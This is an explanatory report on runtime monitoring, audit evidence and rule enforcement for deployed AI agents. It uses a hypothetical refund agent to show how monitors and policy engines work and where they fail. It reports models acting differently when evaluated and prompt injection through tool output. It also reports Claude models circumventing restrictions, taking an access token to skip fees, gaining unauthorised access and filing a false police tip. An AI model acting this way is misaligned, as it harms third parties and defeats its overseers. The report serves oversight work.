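# Runtime monitoring and audit evidence tools for deployed AI systems, and how far they can replace human accountability

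## What does an AI governance platform do?

An AI governance platform is software that keeps an inventory of an organisation's AI systems, monitors them, applies rules to them and stores evidence about them in one place. According to *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), a buyers' guide from the technology research firm Gartner, these products exist to define, approve and enforce an organisation's AI policies centrally. Buyers want to prevent costly mistakes by systems that deal with customers and money, and to be able to show a regulator or an auditor at any time that those systems kept to the rules.

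Much of the recent demand concerns agents, which are AI systems that act through other software, for example by querying a database, sending an email or making a payment. Each request an agent makes to another program is called a tool call. An agent that gets a shop's refund policy wrong may pay out money, whereas a chatbot would only misinform the customer.

The company that runs an AI agent often did not build it, so the European Union's AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. Under the Act's definitions, as reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority.

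A hypothetical retailer has bought an AI agent to handle refunds. The software company that built the agent is the provider, and the retailer is the deployer. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. It takes 100,000 actions a day, and 1 in 10,000 of them breaks the retailer's policy, for example by refunding an order after the 30-day limit or refunding the same order twice. That makes 10 violations a day, or about 300 a month, scattered among the actions that follow policy.

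### Why testing before release is not enough

Companies now commonly test AI systems before release, and these tests catch faults. But *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, gives several reasons why testing before release is not enough. A system can respond differently to the same input at different times. Most tests run in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently once deployed.

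Agents make the problem harder. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions an agent might take, because people use agents to avoid having to specify the steps. Testing behaviour over many steps also costs far more than testing single answers, and they think most deployers can't afford reliable coverage. Reading only the agent's final answers is not enough, because an agent can call a real tool with the wrong parameters, misrepresent what the tool returned, or report success after a failure.

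A modest test of the refund agent can reveal little about rare faults. Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 test actions before launch, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking policy. The probability of seeing no violations is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the retailer would need roughly 30,000 test actions, plus someone who could recognise the violation.

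That calculation also assumes that the test resembles live use, which may soon stop being true. Customers learn which stories get results, and the retailer adds products that no test case covered. Some inputs are hostile. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) traces much of the later work on agent security to Greshake and colleagues, who established in 2023 that malicious content in a tool's output can take over an agent's behaviour. A fraudster could put such text in the gift-message field of an order, where the agent would read it months after the last test. The system itself may also change, and the definition of an AI system on the European Commission's *Article 3* page on the AI Act expressly allows for "adaptiveness after deployment".

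*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the AI Act for relying largely on reports that companies make before a system reaches the market, even though many of the risks of agents become apparent only in the setting where a deployer uses them. Some of the checking therefore has to happen while the system is in use. Runtime monitoring means observing an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions and performance while it is working, and most of a platform's other functions depend on it.

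### One refund, from request to record

A customer asks a retailer to refund a €240 coffee machine, delivered twelve days ago, because its water tank is cracked. By the time her message arrives, the platform should already list the refund agent in its **inventory**, with the agent's purpose, the model it runs on, the tools it may use and the person accountable for it. Microsoft's Foundry, a system for building and running agents, also gives each agent its own identity. Microsoft says this lets administrators find, manage and audit agents much as they do other identities in the organisation. If a department launches an agent without registering it, every later step may miss it.

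**Data collection** starts with the message. The platform builds a trace, the linked record of the steps the AI system took to handle one request. In the usual design, described in Google Cloud's documentation, each operation produces a record called a span. All the spans of one request share an identifier, so software can reassemble them even when they come from different services. In the coffee machine case, the spans would cover the incoming message, the order lookup, the retrieval of the refund policy, the request to pay €240 and the reply to the customer.

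The **rule engine** compares these steps with company policy. In Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs*, each rule, or "control", specifies a risk, where to check for it and what to do if it is found. The four places to check are the user's input (for the refund agent, the customer's message), the tool call (the request to pay), the tool's response (the order record from the database, where the fraudster's gift message would appear) and the output (the final reply). The retailer requires a person to approve any refund above €200, so the engine holds the payment.

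The platform writes that decision to the **evidence store**, recording the payment requested, the rule and its version, the time and the outcome. The store is meant to hold audit evidence, which means records that let someone other than the operator establish what happened and whether it followed the rules. The **workflow** component also puts the held payment into a supervisor's queue. She looks at the order and the customer's photograph and approves the refund, the payment goes through, and the platform adds her approval to the record. The same component handles incidents. If the accounts department finds two weeks later that a shop assistant had already refunded the machine in cash, someone opens a case, attaches the trace and decides whether the rules need changing.

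The coffee machine is an easy case because the rule tests a number that appears in the tool call. A refund of €60 on day 34 is also easy to catch, provided that somebody wrote a rule about dates and the engine receives the delivery date. But if a customer returns an empty box, nothing in the payment request shows it. The engine can apply only the parts of company policy that someone has turned into a test on available data, and it can check only requests that pass through it. Microsoft states that the controls in its AI Gateway, a checkpoint for traffic to models and tools, apply to traffic routed through the gateway. If the refund agent also has an older connection to the payment system that bypasses the gateway, those controls do not apply to payments made through that connection.

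### Observing, blocking, measuring and proving

AI governance platforms have four functions that are worth separating, because a product can perform one well and another hardly at all. Vendors tend to market them all as a single thing called governance.

Observing means recording what the agent does. As analyst Dion Hinchcliffe writes in Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), "A perfectly logged agent can spend the budget before anybody reads the log." If the agent pays a refund on day 45, for example, a platform that only observes will store a complete trace of the payment but won't stop it.

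Blocking, which means checking an action against a rule before it takes effect, would have kept the money in the account. But a badly written rule will also block valid claims.

Measuring compares the agent's behaviour over a period with a target. Suppose the retailer aims to keep 99.9% of actions within policy. At 100,000 actions a day, that target allows 100 violations, so an agent that commits only 10 meets it easily. The score is accurate and may help the manager decide whether to keep the agent running, but it doesn't show which ten refunds were bad.

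Proving what a system did is mainly for outsiders. An auditor who asks about one refund from last March needs a record that still exists, covers that refund and does not depend on the retailer's word. A live dashboard that gives engineers everything they need may still fail any of these requirements, for instance if its data expire after a week or an administrator can edit them.

Microsoft's 2026 governance architecture divides the work in a similar way. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement* describes four functions, which Microsoft calls policy, control, visibility and proof, across nine domains, including data governance, security, and identity and access. The functions form a loop in which policies set requirements and classify risks, and controls translate these into access rights and runtime rules. Observability tools record what the system does,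 while evaluations test its quality and safety before release and in production. Audit processes then turn telemetry, the data that running systems emit about their operation, into evidence for compliance and for investigating incidents.

Control here corresponds to blocking, visibility to observing, and evaluations to measuring. Policy matches none of the four functions above because it comes before them. People at the retailer have to decide whether to refund a cracked coffee machine on day 31 before software has a rule to apply.

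If the loop takes its audit evidence from telemetry, anything the monitoring fails to capture will also be missing from the audit. *Beyond Component Testing* reviews the research and concludes that most papers on monitoring specify local safeguards, and that a full stack connecting requirements and runtime evidence to audit-ready records is still missing. Microsoft's architecture is a proposal for such a stack, and each company would have to test whether the connections hold in its own systems.

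### Two kinds of product

The market for these platforms is still small. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecast spending of $492 million on AI governance in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030, which implies growth of at least 19% a year. In Gartner's 2025 survey of 360 organisations, those with a platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance than those without. This is weak evidence that the software works, since the companies that buy it are presumably those that already take governance seriously.

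Gartner's first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms followed on 16 June 2026, according to a citation by Holistic AI. The Magic Quadrant is Gartner's standard chart for comparing vendors, and this one covers 13, including Holistic AI, IBM, OneTrust, SAP, ServiceNow and the specialist firm Credo AI. The companion guide, dated a day later, compares them on 13 capabilities, most of which concern registers, risk assessments, approvals, reports and records. Enforcement appears in only one, together with policy management. Many of these products grew out of, or compete with, the compliance software that large companies already own.

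Other products sit on the data path, the route that requests and tool calls take between an agent and the systems it uses. Gateways and guardrails can stop traffic there, and observability tools record it. *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* (Whiting, 2026) describes one such tool, Arize AX, which tracks an agent's steps and where errors or delays occur. Larger firms have been buying companies that make these products. In January 2026, the database company ClickHouse acquired Langfuse, which makes tools for tracking and testing AI applications. In April 2026, Cisco bought Galileo, whose product includes guardrails for systems in production.

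Hinchcliffe, who compared 23 offerings using public documents, describes the resulting split as one between reach and authority. One product may list every AI system in a company but control only some of them. Another may block a tool call reliably but hold little information about the business obligation behind the rule. The retailer could easily own one of each, with the signed refund policy in its compliance product and the €200 threshold in its gateway. If management lowered the threshold to €150 and nobody updated the gateway, both products would still work as advertised, but the agent would repeatedly break the new policy.

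### What accountability requires

Vendors promise accountability as well as records and controls. Microsoft says on its Foundry page that every agent starts inside an "approved, observable, and accountable boundary". Software can plausibly deliver the first two qualities, but "accountable" has a more exact meaning in the study of government, which is harder to satisfy.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens developed the definition to examine the institutions of the European Union, but it applies easily to a company. The retailer and the manager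 who runs its refund operation are both actors. A consumer-protection authority can serve as a forum for the retailer, and the board's audit committee can serve as a forum for the manager.

In practice, the actor first informs the forum about what it did, the forum then questions the information or the conduct, and finally the forum passes judgment. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition because without it the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be fines, a lost job or bad publicity, and they can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an audit office may expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

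Bovens insists that transparency does not amount to accountability. Open information helps a forum do its work, but publishing it obliges nobody to examine it. The retailer could put every trace of its refund agent on a public website and still be accountable to no one. It would become accountable if an authority could demand to know why the agent refused a customer with a valid claim, and could penalise the retailer for a bad answer. Auditability, the property of a system that leaves enough trustworthy evidence for others to judge its conduct, has the same limit, because it does not oblige anyone to make that judgement.

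The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Bovens follows an account that traces the idea to 1085, when William I required England's property holders to give a count of what they owned. An AI governance platform is well suited to keeping such a count. But accountability now also requires someone to answer for their conduct, justify it, take questions, be judged and face consequences. Which of these parts can software perform?

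## How is an AI system monitored while it runs, and what does monitoring miss?

Accountability starts with information about what an actor did. In a company that runs an AI agent, most of that information comes from runtime monitoring. The simplest layers of monitoring measure the system's speed and cost, while the most ambitious use another AI system to judge whether an action was right. For the retailer, a layer is useful in practice if it helps someone find the 10 refund actions a day that break policy.

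### Speed, errors and cost

Engineers monitor AI agents with the same basic measures they have long used for ordinary software. Latency is the time a system takes to respond, and the error rate is the share of requests that fail. Cost depends largely on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, because providers charge for them. Whiting observes that the tools for this kind of monitoring are relatively mature, but that vendors designed them to warn of problems such as a failing server or an overloaded network.

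Average latency can hide slow responses, so engineers usually look at percentiles. If the 95th percentile is eight seconds, 1 request in 20 takes longer than that. When a system sends its answer piece by piece, the wait for the first piece also matters. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* therefore defines one measure for the duration of the whole operation and another for the time to the first piece.

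These numbers can reveal some misbehaviour. If the refund agent gets stuck and looks up the same order forty times, its latency and cost will jump. But a refund on day 45 takes as long and uses as many tokens as a refund on day 20, and the payment system reports success for both. All 10 daily violations could go through without changing any of these numbers.

### Traces and the OpenTelemetry conventions

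A trace holds more, because it links the steps that led to the payment. But a company that wants to combine traces from several products needs those products to use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, publishes such names, called semantic conventions, including a set for generative AI. According to its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, each call to a model that produces a response or requests a tool call gets its own span, whose name should combine the operation and the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the scheme to agents.

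The conventions have grown quickly but are unfinished. Greptime (2026), in a review of successive versions, lists an event for recording evaluation results, spans for retrieving documents, and conventions for MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository, which had made no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). On 4 December everything in the repository still had the status "Development", which means that names can change (Holloran, 2026, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*). A retailer that builds its dashboards or audit queries on the current names may therefore have to rebuild them.

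Someone also has to write the code that produces the spans. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), supporting each new AI framework means finding places to attach the code, matching the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. This takes substantial engineering time, and the project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it while engineers review the agents' plans and code.

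A trace can follow the conventions closely and still mislead. In Holloran's example, a busy model provider rejects a call and the software automatically retries it. If the span covers only the second attempt, the chart shows one fast call, although the customer waited through both. Token counts can mislead too. OpenAI's input token count includes text cached from earlier calls, while Anthropic's excludes it and reports it separately. Suppose the refund agent sends 10,000 tokens, of which 9,000 are cached. A dashboard that copies each provider's figure will show 10,000 tokens for OpenAI and 1,000 for Anthropic, for identical work. Under the conventions, the count should include cached text, so someone has to add the cached tokens to Anthropic's figure.

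For governance, the contents of the trace matter more than its token counts. The OpenTelemetry conventions leave out prompts, answers and the arguments of tool calls unless a company switches their recording on. This default is reasonable because, as Holloran points out, prompts contain customers' personal data, can exceed the size limits of storage systems, and often end up with a tracing vendor whose access controls are looser than those of the company's own database. But the arguments of a tool call include the refund amount, so a default trace of the €240 coffee machine refund would show that the agent called the payment tool, but not the amount. The retailer has to decide which fields it needs to check whether the agent followed its policy, and then record and protect them.

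Many companies also save money by keeping only a sample of traces. The software often chooses which traces to keep as they begin, before anyone could know whether the refund will be a bad one. If the retailer keeps 1% of traces this way, it will store the trace of a violation about once every ten days. Other software decides once a trace is complete, which helps only if something in the trace marks it as suspicious.

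### Drift

With enough traces, a company can compare one period with another. Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how it behaves, compared with a reference period. A common measure of it is the population stability index, or PSI, which lenders have long used to check whether current loan applicants still resemble those on whom they built a credit score. The analyst sorts cases into bands and compares each band's share in the two periods:

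PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of cases in band i during the reference period, aᵢ is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the retailer sorts refunds by amount and compares January with a typical month of the previous autumn.

| Refund amount | Autumn share (e) | January share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €25 | 40% | 20% | 0.139 |
| €25 to under €100 | 35% | 30% | 0.008 |
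| €100 to €200 | 15% | 25% | 0.051 |
| Over €200 | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.335 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term can be negative and a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates little change and one above 0.25 indicates a large change. January's PSI of 0.335 would therefore set off an alarm.

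But the agent may be applying the policy correctly to every return. Customers are returning Christmas presents, which cost more than the things they buy for themselves. The number doesn't show whether the agent has got worse, but it is still useful to the manager, because the share of refunds above the €200 approval threshold has risen from 10% to 25% and the supervisor will need help.

Small samples can also cause a false alarm. If the retailer took two batches of 50 refunds from the same population and used these four bands, chance alone would give an average PSI of roughly 0.12. The result also depends on the choice of bands, and the formula doesn't work with an empty band unless the analyst merges it with another or replaces the zero with a small number.

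The opposite failure, missing a real fault, is more dangerous. If the agent has misread the refund policy since its first day, its errors are already part of the reference period, and a comparison with that period will find no change. A new fault can also be too rare to register. Even if a perfect detector sorted every action into "violation" or "compliant", a rise from 10 violations a day to 50 would only increase their share from 0.01% to 0.05%. This fivefold increase would produce a PSI of about 0.0006, far below 0.1.

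A company can monitor changes in the system's parts as well as in its data. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) give the example of a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness and looks up documents before answering. Three weeks after its assessment, the team rebuilds the document index, and the share of answers containing invented statements rises from 4% to 9%. Nobody orders a new assessment because the model has not changed. The framework they propose would compare a hash of the document collection, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one taken at the assessment. It would also watch for changes to prompts and add-on model components, shifts in the distribution of outputs, and unexpected new abilities. Depending on the signal, it would start an automatic retest within four hours, add a manual risk review within 48 hours, or require a full reassessment.

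The case is hypothetical, but the approach has a clear advantage over PSI because a changed hash shows what changed and when. It doesn't show whether the new documents made the answers better or worse, and to judge that, someone has to know which answers were wrong.

### When the right answer comes late, or never

Ground truth is the right answer for each case, which a company can use to score its system. A test set includes it, but in live use it may take weeks to arrive. Warehouse staff learn that a customer returned an empty box only when someone opens the parcel, and the accounts department may need two weeks to notice that the retailer refunded the same order twice. At 10 violations a day, the agent could commit 140 in those two weeks before anyone confirms the first.

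The delay also makes the most recent figures on a chart too low. If half of all violations take more than two weeks to come to light, the confirmed count for the last two weeks will be at most half its eventual total, and probably well below that, because the newest violations have had only a day or two to surface. A manager who compares that count with older figures will see an apparent improvement even if the violation rate has not changed.

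Some of the agent's mistakes are never reported, and the unreported ones aren't a random sample. A customer who receives money against the rules has little reason to report it. A customer the agent wrongly refuses may complain or may shop elsewhere. A retailer that relies on complaints will therefore hear about some wrongful refusals and almost no wrongful payments.

The usual remedy is to have people grade a random sample. Paul and Nandy call this "statistical" oversight in their framework: the system acts alone, and reviewers check enough cases to detect a specified deviation with a specified confidence. Sampling works well for common faults, but detecting an increase in rare ones takes much more grading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 4% to 9%, at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers would need to grade about 380 answers from before the change and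 380 from after it. For the refund agent, detecting a fivefold rise from 1 violation in 10,000 actions to 5 would take about 29,000 graded actions from each period.

The experts whose judgments are used to test a monitoring tool also make mistakes. Paul and Nandy tested their framework on two company systems, an advisory chatbot and a content generator, by comparing its automated checks with a manual audit by experts. The checks reproduced all of the audit's findings, which is a useful result, but the comparison could not reveal faults that both the experts and the software missed.

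### Classifiers and model judges

No retailer can pay people to grade 100,000 actions a day, so companies use models for part of the work. A classifier is a model that scores each message or action, usually after training on labelled examples, and the company sets the score threshold for an alert. A model judge is a language model that grades or flags an AI system's outputs or actions. It receives written criteria and the material to grade, such as the refund policy and the trace of one refund, and returns a verdict. The retailer can change the criteria by editing the text, without retraining the model.

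An automated judge that can read the whole conversation is the only automated layer with much chance of catching a violation that can be detected only by reading. For example, a customer might write that their coffee machine arrived "a few weeks ago, before my holiday", while the agent enters last Tuesday as the arrival date in the payment request. A rule that checks that date would find nothing wrong, but the judge might notice the conflict.

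Commercial tools already offer such grading. Whiting reports that Arize AX automatically evaluates answers at scale for invented statements, toxic language and general correctness. AI developers also use classifiers on their own agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its testing environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

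A single accuracy figure is nearly useless for judging these monitors, because a monitor that approved every action of the refund agent would be right 99.99% of the time and catch no violations. The two rates that matter are the share of real violations the monitor catches and the share of compliant actions it wrongly flags. The first is harder to measure because it requires known violations, and the retailer may have only those that somebody happened to find.

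### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the retailer buys a monitor that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant actions. It catches 9 of the day's 10 violations and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 compliant actions. Staff therefore receive about 1,009 alerts and would have to review about 112 for each violation they find.

The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is

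share real = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the share of violations caught, f is the share of compliant actions wrongly flagged, and b is the base rate, the share of all actions that are violations. When violations are rare, the result depends heavily on b. On a test set in which half of the actions are violations, 99% of the same monitor's alerts would be correct. The vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, and the retailer would still receive a thousand false alerts a day.

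If the retailer's monitor caught every violation but still flagged 1% of compliant actions, the share of alerts that are real would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of the alerts to be real, a monitor that caught 90% of violations could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 compliant actions.

The invented base rate of 1 in 10,000 is not extreme. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's automated monitoring detected the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses), or 1 in 10,000. It detected clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000. The true rates would be higher if the monitoring missed cases. At a base rate of 1 in 500,000, the retailer's monitor would produce more than 5,000 false alerts for each real one.

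Companies therefore often add a second check, which examines only what the first one flagged. Because it handles about 1,000 actions a day instead of 100,000, it can use a slower, more expensive model and read the full trace. The table shows results for different shares of false alerts removed, assuming the second check keeps 90% of the real violations it receives.

| Arrangement | Alerts a day | Real violations among them | Share real | Violations missed a day |
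|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% | 1 |
| Second check removes 95% of false alerts | 58 | 8.1 | 14% | 1.9 |
| Second check removes 50% of false alerts | 508 | 8.1 | 1.6% | 1.9 |

In the better case, staff receive 58 alerts a day, of which about one in seven is real, and they could plausibly review them all. But the retailer misses nearly twice as many violations, because the second check discards some real ones and never receives those the first monitor missed.

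Whether the better case is realistic depends on how similar the two checks are. If both use models that misread the same clause of the policy, for example by counting the 30 days from the order instead of the delivery, the second model will confirm many of the first one's mistakes, and the result will be closer to the bottom row. A check that draws on different evidence, such as the delivery company's own records, is more likely to correct them. The same errors will affect any compliance rate the retailer calculates from the judge's verdicts.

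### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real two-stage search, with its numbers, for cases in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A faulty configuration had connected the models to the open internet, although they had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access.

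In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search, carried out by an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. Even a perfect judge would have missed this incident, because the transcripts it was given did not include the relevant ones.

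Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The reduction is impressive, since no team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts, let alone 481 million. But finding four out of four incidents is weak evidence of accuracy. A scan with only a 47% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time, if the chances were independent. These chances probably weren't, because all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner, and the company already knew about them when it ran the scan. The published figures also omit the number of false alarms Claude raised in the second stage, so readers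 can't tell how much work remained for people.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A month later, Anthropic reported a different set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). These occurred in its own tests and internal work, not in a customer's deployment, so they can't show how often agents misbehave at companies like the retailer, or how quickly a commercial governance platform would detect it. But they do show how an action can go unnoticed even at a company that develops the model, runs the test and has a strong interest in finding such actions.

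The report groups the behaviour into four categories: Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts one of these cases, in which Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction that blocks its task when it should stop. The company judged the real-world impact minimal.

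The best-known case began on 18 July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an automated exercise in which it invented and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

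Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, according to the police account in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It told the department on 7 October by that account, or 8 October according to a note in Anthropic's own report. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before the discovery, and Anthropic says it informed the police as soon as it finished its technical review.

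The police had a record of the tip all along but knew nothing of the incident until Anthropic contacted them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the submission in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never sent on for investigation. The spam label limited the damage, but it also meant nobody had a reason to ask where the tip had come from.

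The instructions for the exercise help explain why such an action is hard to catch. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny. A monitor that checked the run only against that list could have passed it, especially since the model had left the personal fields blank. Measuring speed and errors would not have helped either, because submitting a false tip takes no longer and causes no more errors than submitting a true one. To catch it, a monitor would have needed a rule that was not in the instructions, such as a ban on giving real organisations false information.

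Anthropic has since built tooling that blocked all the described cases in testing. This shows that the tooling can stop known failures, which is easier than catching unfamiliar ones. Anthropic apparently recognises this, since it has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

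## How can a platform stop an action before it takes effect?

In runtime enforcement, software checks each action against a rule before the action takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. This is more selective than turning off internet access, as Anthropic did for its evaluations, because that stopped harmless actions along with harmful ones.

### From proposal to decision

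To take an action such as issuing a refund, a language model produces text that names a tool and gives its arguments, in this case the refund tool, an order number and €60. Ordinary software then carries out the request, so a platform can stop the action by checking the request before it runs. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source system that works this way. A small library inside the agent's software intercepts each tool call, sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway, and pauses the agent until the gateway responds. The response is "allow", "block" or "pending". If it is "pending", the agent stays paused for up to five minutes while a reviewer decides.

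*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) lists four places where a company can intercept an agent's calls: a wrapper around each tool in the agent's own code, a gateway in front of a tool server, a proxy on the agent's network path, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. In Shaw's system, Oathpost, all four query the same policy decision point, the service that evaluates the rules, so the company needs to write its policy only once.

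The decision point needs more than the tool's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents in cloud software, treats a list of permitted tools as necessary but insufficient, because a permitted tool can still do harm when called with the wrong arguments. The refund agent needs the refund tool to do its job, but whether a particular refund breaks policy depends on the order, amount and date. The design's gateway therefore identifies the agent, user and tool to the rule engine, and also sends it the arguments and some facts about the session.

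The engine should also run where the agent can't tamper with it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) puts the software that interprets the rules in a more privileged part of the machine and uses hardware memory protection to separate it from the agents.

### One refund rule, three calls

The retailer could write its refund rule like this:

```
before issue_refund(order, amount):
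    look up the order in the order database
    if the delivery date is missing:                       HOLD
    if today − delivery date > 30 days:                    BLOCK
    if amount + earlier refunds on order > price paid:     BLOCK
    if amount > €200 and no approval covers this refund:   HOLD
    otherwise:                                             ALLOW
```

The engine checks the list from top to bottom and stops at the first line that applies. Suppose the agent proposes three refunds, each for the full price of a product that nobody has refunded before.

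| Proposed refund | Delivered | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| €35 for a kettle | 9 days ago | ALLOW | No earlier line applies |
| €60 for a toaster | 34 days ago | BLOCK | More than 30 days |
| €240 for a coffee machine | 12 days ago | HOLD | More than €200 without approval |

Once the supervisor approves the coffee machine, the platform checks the call against the rule again and lets it through. Her approval should cover only that order and amount, and should work only once. Otherwise the agent could use it for another payment. When Oathpost decides on a call, it can mark the approval as used in the same step.

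The rule takes the delivery date from the order database because an agent that has misread a customer's message may put the wrong date in its request. The check on earlier refunds will miss a cash refund in a shop unless the tills record it in the same database. The rule also blocks a €240 refund on day 34 outright, so someone has to write an exception if the retailer wants a supervisor to consider late claims for expensive products.

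*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and an action to enforce. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the enforced action is asking the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the task, run a predefined action or make the model re-examine its plan.

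### What Rego and Cedar contribute

The retailer could write its refund rule into the agent's own code, but it would then have to change the rule in every agent whenever the policy changed. General rule languages keep policy in separate files. Two common ones are Rego, used by the open-source engine Open Policy Agent, and Amazon's Cedar. An engineer writes the conditions for allowing a request, and the engine checks each request against them. The same request, data and policy version should always produce the same result, so the retailer can test a rule before using it and rerun it later on a disputed case. The engine can also report the basis for a decision. Oathpost's decision point, which uses Rego alongside a second engine, reports whether the call passed or failed each rule, or whether the rule did not apply.

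Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that such engines don't suffice for agents. They evaluate one request at a time, with no memory of the session. They treat the caller as a single party, even when a person has delegated a task to one agent and that agent has delegated part of it to another. And they can only allow or refuse an action, though a company may want to pause it, change its arguments or undo it.

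Tallam's last point is too strong for Rego, because Rego rules can return structured answers such as "hold", although other software must then carry out the hold. A gateway can also make up for some of the engine's missing memory by sending it a running count with each request, as Oathpost does for recent calls. Tallam thinks this leads to errors and delay, which is plausible for a long and complicated session, but it should work well enough for keeping a total of one customer's refunds. Tallam's own design keeps an existing rule language for single requests and adds software around it to track sessions and delegation.

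### Rules that software can decide

The refund rule above depends only on recorded facts, such as the amount, the delivery date and any prior approval. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls such machine-checkable rules structural policies. A rule about who may receive the money would also qualify. The retailer's handbook probably also requires staff to treat customers fairly, not to mislead them and to act in their interest, but no field in the order database records whether a refusal was fair.

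*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) analyses three agent benchmarks, one of which includes an airline's customer-service agent. It estimates that fixed checks could enforce 74% of the requirements, and that 95% of those need only simple, lightweight checks, mostly on the arguments of a tool call. About 70% of all the requirements could therefore be enforced by checks not much more complicated than the refund rule.

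The share may well be lower in a real company's handbook, because the researchers needed benchmarks with precise rules. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks they reviewed, 85% stated no verifiable requirements. One told the agent to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word.

A fixed check, where one is possible, is much more reliable than an instruction to the agent. When Hong and colleagues gave agents the enforceable rules only as instructions, the agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Better models break rules less often. On the benchmark with the airline agent, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Current models presumably do better, but even a low violation rate doesn't guarantee that any single payment will follow the rules.

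The checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. The researchers suggest that a blocked agent gets clear feedback and can try a permitted alternative, whereas an unblocked one may finish with the wrong result.

### Rules that need judgement

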